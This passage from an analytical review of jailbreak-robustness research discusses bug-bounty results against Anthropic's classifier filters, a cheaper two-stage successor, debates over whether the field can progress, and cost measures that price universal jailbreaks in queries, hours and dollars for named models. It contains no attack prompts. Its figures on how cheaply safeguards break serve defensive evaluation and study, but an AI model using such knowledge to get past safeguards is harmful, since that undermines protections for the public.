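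This result doesn't contradict the earlier bounty's, because the prototype was much stricter and zero breaks in 3,000 hours is weaker evidence than it sounds. If breaks occurred at random at a constant rate, a system that breaks once every 1,000 hours on average would have about a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 hours. The rate probably isn't constant, since participants learn as they go.

Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses as they appeared. Both points seem fair, but the second makes it harder to say what the test measured, because a company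 that keeps repairing its filters is no longer defending a fixed classifier.

### The successor system

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the computation the filters need and apparently made them harder to break. The new system checks each reply together with the message that prompted it, in two stages. The first stage is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of values Claude already computes as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. If the sum is high enough, a separate classifier checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

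In a one-month trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% more computation. The table compares this final system with three earlier ones. An attack counts as a serious break if it drew out at least half the detail an unguarded model gives on more than five of eight questions.

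| System | Attack queries | Serious breaks | Traffic refused | Computing cost of filters (previous generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the final system and found no jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions. The one serious break took 30 hours to find.

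Cunningham and colleagues call this the most robust of the four systems. It may well be, but a single break is very little evidence. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 serious breaks on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time. There is better evidence that the system needs much less computation.

Anthropic also describes the new refusal rate as 87% lower than the original system's, comparing 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%. The new rate is only about a third lower than the 0.073% in the table.

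The two-stage system without a probe shows how much the outcome depends on who does the testing. No participant in its bounty program found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all the questions. But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Whether this research can make progress

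Rando and colleagues argue that work on language model robustness is likely to go worse than work on image robustness did. Two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had broken many of the image defenses that failed. Image robustness was a "toy" problem with a clear goal, a simple bound and strong automatic attacks, yet it remains largely unsolved after a decade. Jailbreaks are harder to define because they lack the clear goal and the bound. They are harder to solve because a defender can't search automatically for the worst attack and train against it, or prove anything about a set of texts that nobody can specify. They are also harder to evaluate because graders make mistakes and companies change their models without notice, so a second team may not be testing the same system as the first.

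Results so far give this view some support. Nasr and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that most of the defenses they tested were far weaker against tailored attacks than their inventors had reported.

Rando and colleagues also discuss several opposing views, including that the problems may only look harder because researchers now face real attackers instead of studying artificial problems. This is a good answer to the complaint that small changes to pixels were never a realistic threat, but it doesn't make the results easier to measure.

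Preventing jailbreaks might also be simpler than classifying images, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain content in every context, whereas an image classifier must answer "cat" for some pictures and not for others. Rando and colleagues reply that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, so it's difficult to define what the chatbot must avoid.

A third view is that several imperfect safeguards together may reduce the risk enough, even if none is robust alone. Rando and colleagues accept that such systems protect users, but object that their complexity and secrecy prevent outsiders from testing them properly.

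Newer models seem harder to break. Rando and colleagues agree that this may be true on average, but say that the worst case has barely improved. The AI Security Institute's results fit both claims. Its experts found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in each of two models released six months apart, but the newer model took about 40 times as much effort. Whether that counts as progress depends on whether the goal is to stop every attacker or only those with less time and skill.

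Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers state whether a paper aims to warn of a real danger or to advance scientific understanding. A warning can be useful even if nobody can define "harmful" exactly, but work aimed at understanding should address a problem precise enough to measure.

Schwinn and colleagues had made a similar proposal in February 2025. One of their examples is to test whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which a program can detect far more reliably than it can detect dangerous advice. Another is to train a model to hide a key and reveal it only in response to one secret input. The tester then knows that a successful attack exists, as in the planted-example test that Zimmermann and colleagues designed for images.

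They also doubted that outsiders would re-test defenses for language models as they had for image classifiers, because large models are expensive to run and attacks on them are inefficient, so many researchers would lack the money or the incentive. Nasr and colleagues' study appeared eight months later, so the prediction was at least partly wrong. But the doubt is reasonable for a system like Anthropic's. The company paid $95,000 for its expert bounty and $55,000 for the public challenge, more than many university groups could spend to check one defense.

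Schwinn and colleagues also raise objections to their own proposal. A defense that succeeds on a simple task may fail in ways the task doesn't cover, just as image classifiers trained against small pixel changes failed under simple changes of color. Work on small, simple problems may also become obsolete as models improve. Finally, the meaning of text can help the defender. A pixel change that fools an image classifier may look like noise, but a reply that explains how to make a weapon must contain the explanation in some form, so a filter has something to detect.

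### Robustness as a cost or a time

If every filter fails eventually, a more useful question is how much effort a break takes. *TRACE* (2026) defines the cost of a successful jailbreak as

average effort per request / attack success rate

and divides it by the same figure for the undefended model. Suppose an attacker spends 20 queries on each request and succeeds on 10% of requests. Each success then costs 200 queries. If the undefended model takes five queries per request and the attacker succeeds on half, each success costs ten, so the defense makes jailbreaks 20 times more expensive. The formula gives no finite cost when every attack fails, and its average can hide a few dangerous requests that are very cheap to break.

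In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) express the cost of finding an attack in dollars. They tried random combinations of known techniques and called a combination universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. In July 2026, finding a universal combination cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they give only a statistical lower limit on the cost for those models.

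These prices assume that the attacker already has the researchers' software, and the test excludes attacks that adapt to the model's replies. For someone with the software, $58 is an upper limit on the cost of the cheapest attack, because a better method could only lower it. The lower limits for the other two models are less informative, since they apply only to this search method. Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but experts at the AI Security Institute had developed one for its safeguards against cyberattacks in six hours, according to The Decoder. OpenAI updated the safeguards afterward, so the two teams may have tested different versions, and the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

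The time until the first break is easier to understand than a dollar cost, but it depends on the testers' skill, the feedback they get and the subject of the requests. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that breaking safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Publishing only the five-hour figure would make the system as a whole seem harder to break than it is.

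Neither measure shows how much the attacker gains. Cunningham and colleagues found that two attack methods lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. A jailbroken model may therefore give confident but wrong instructions, and a novice couldn't easily spot the errors.

Both measures also describe the first attacker better than later ones. Finding a jailbreak may take an expert 30 hours, but anyone who gets a copy can use it with almost no effort until the company repairs the filter. The harm then depends on how quickly the company notices, which no test of a fixed filter can measure. An attacker who has the model's parameters can get past an external filter with almost no effort by running the model without it.
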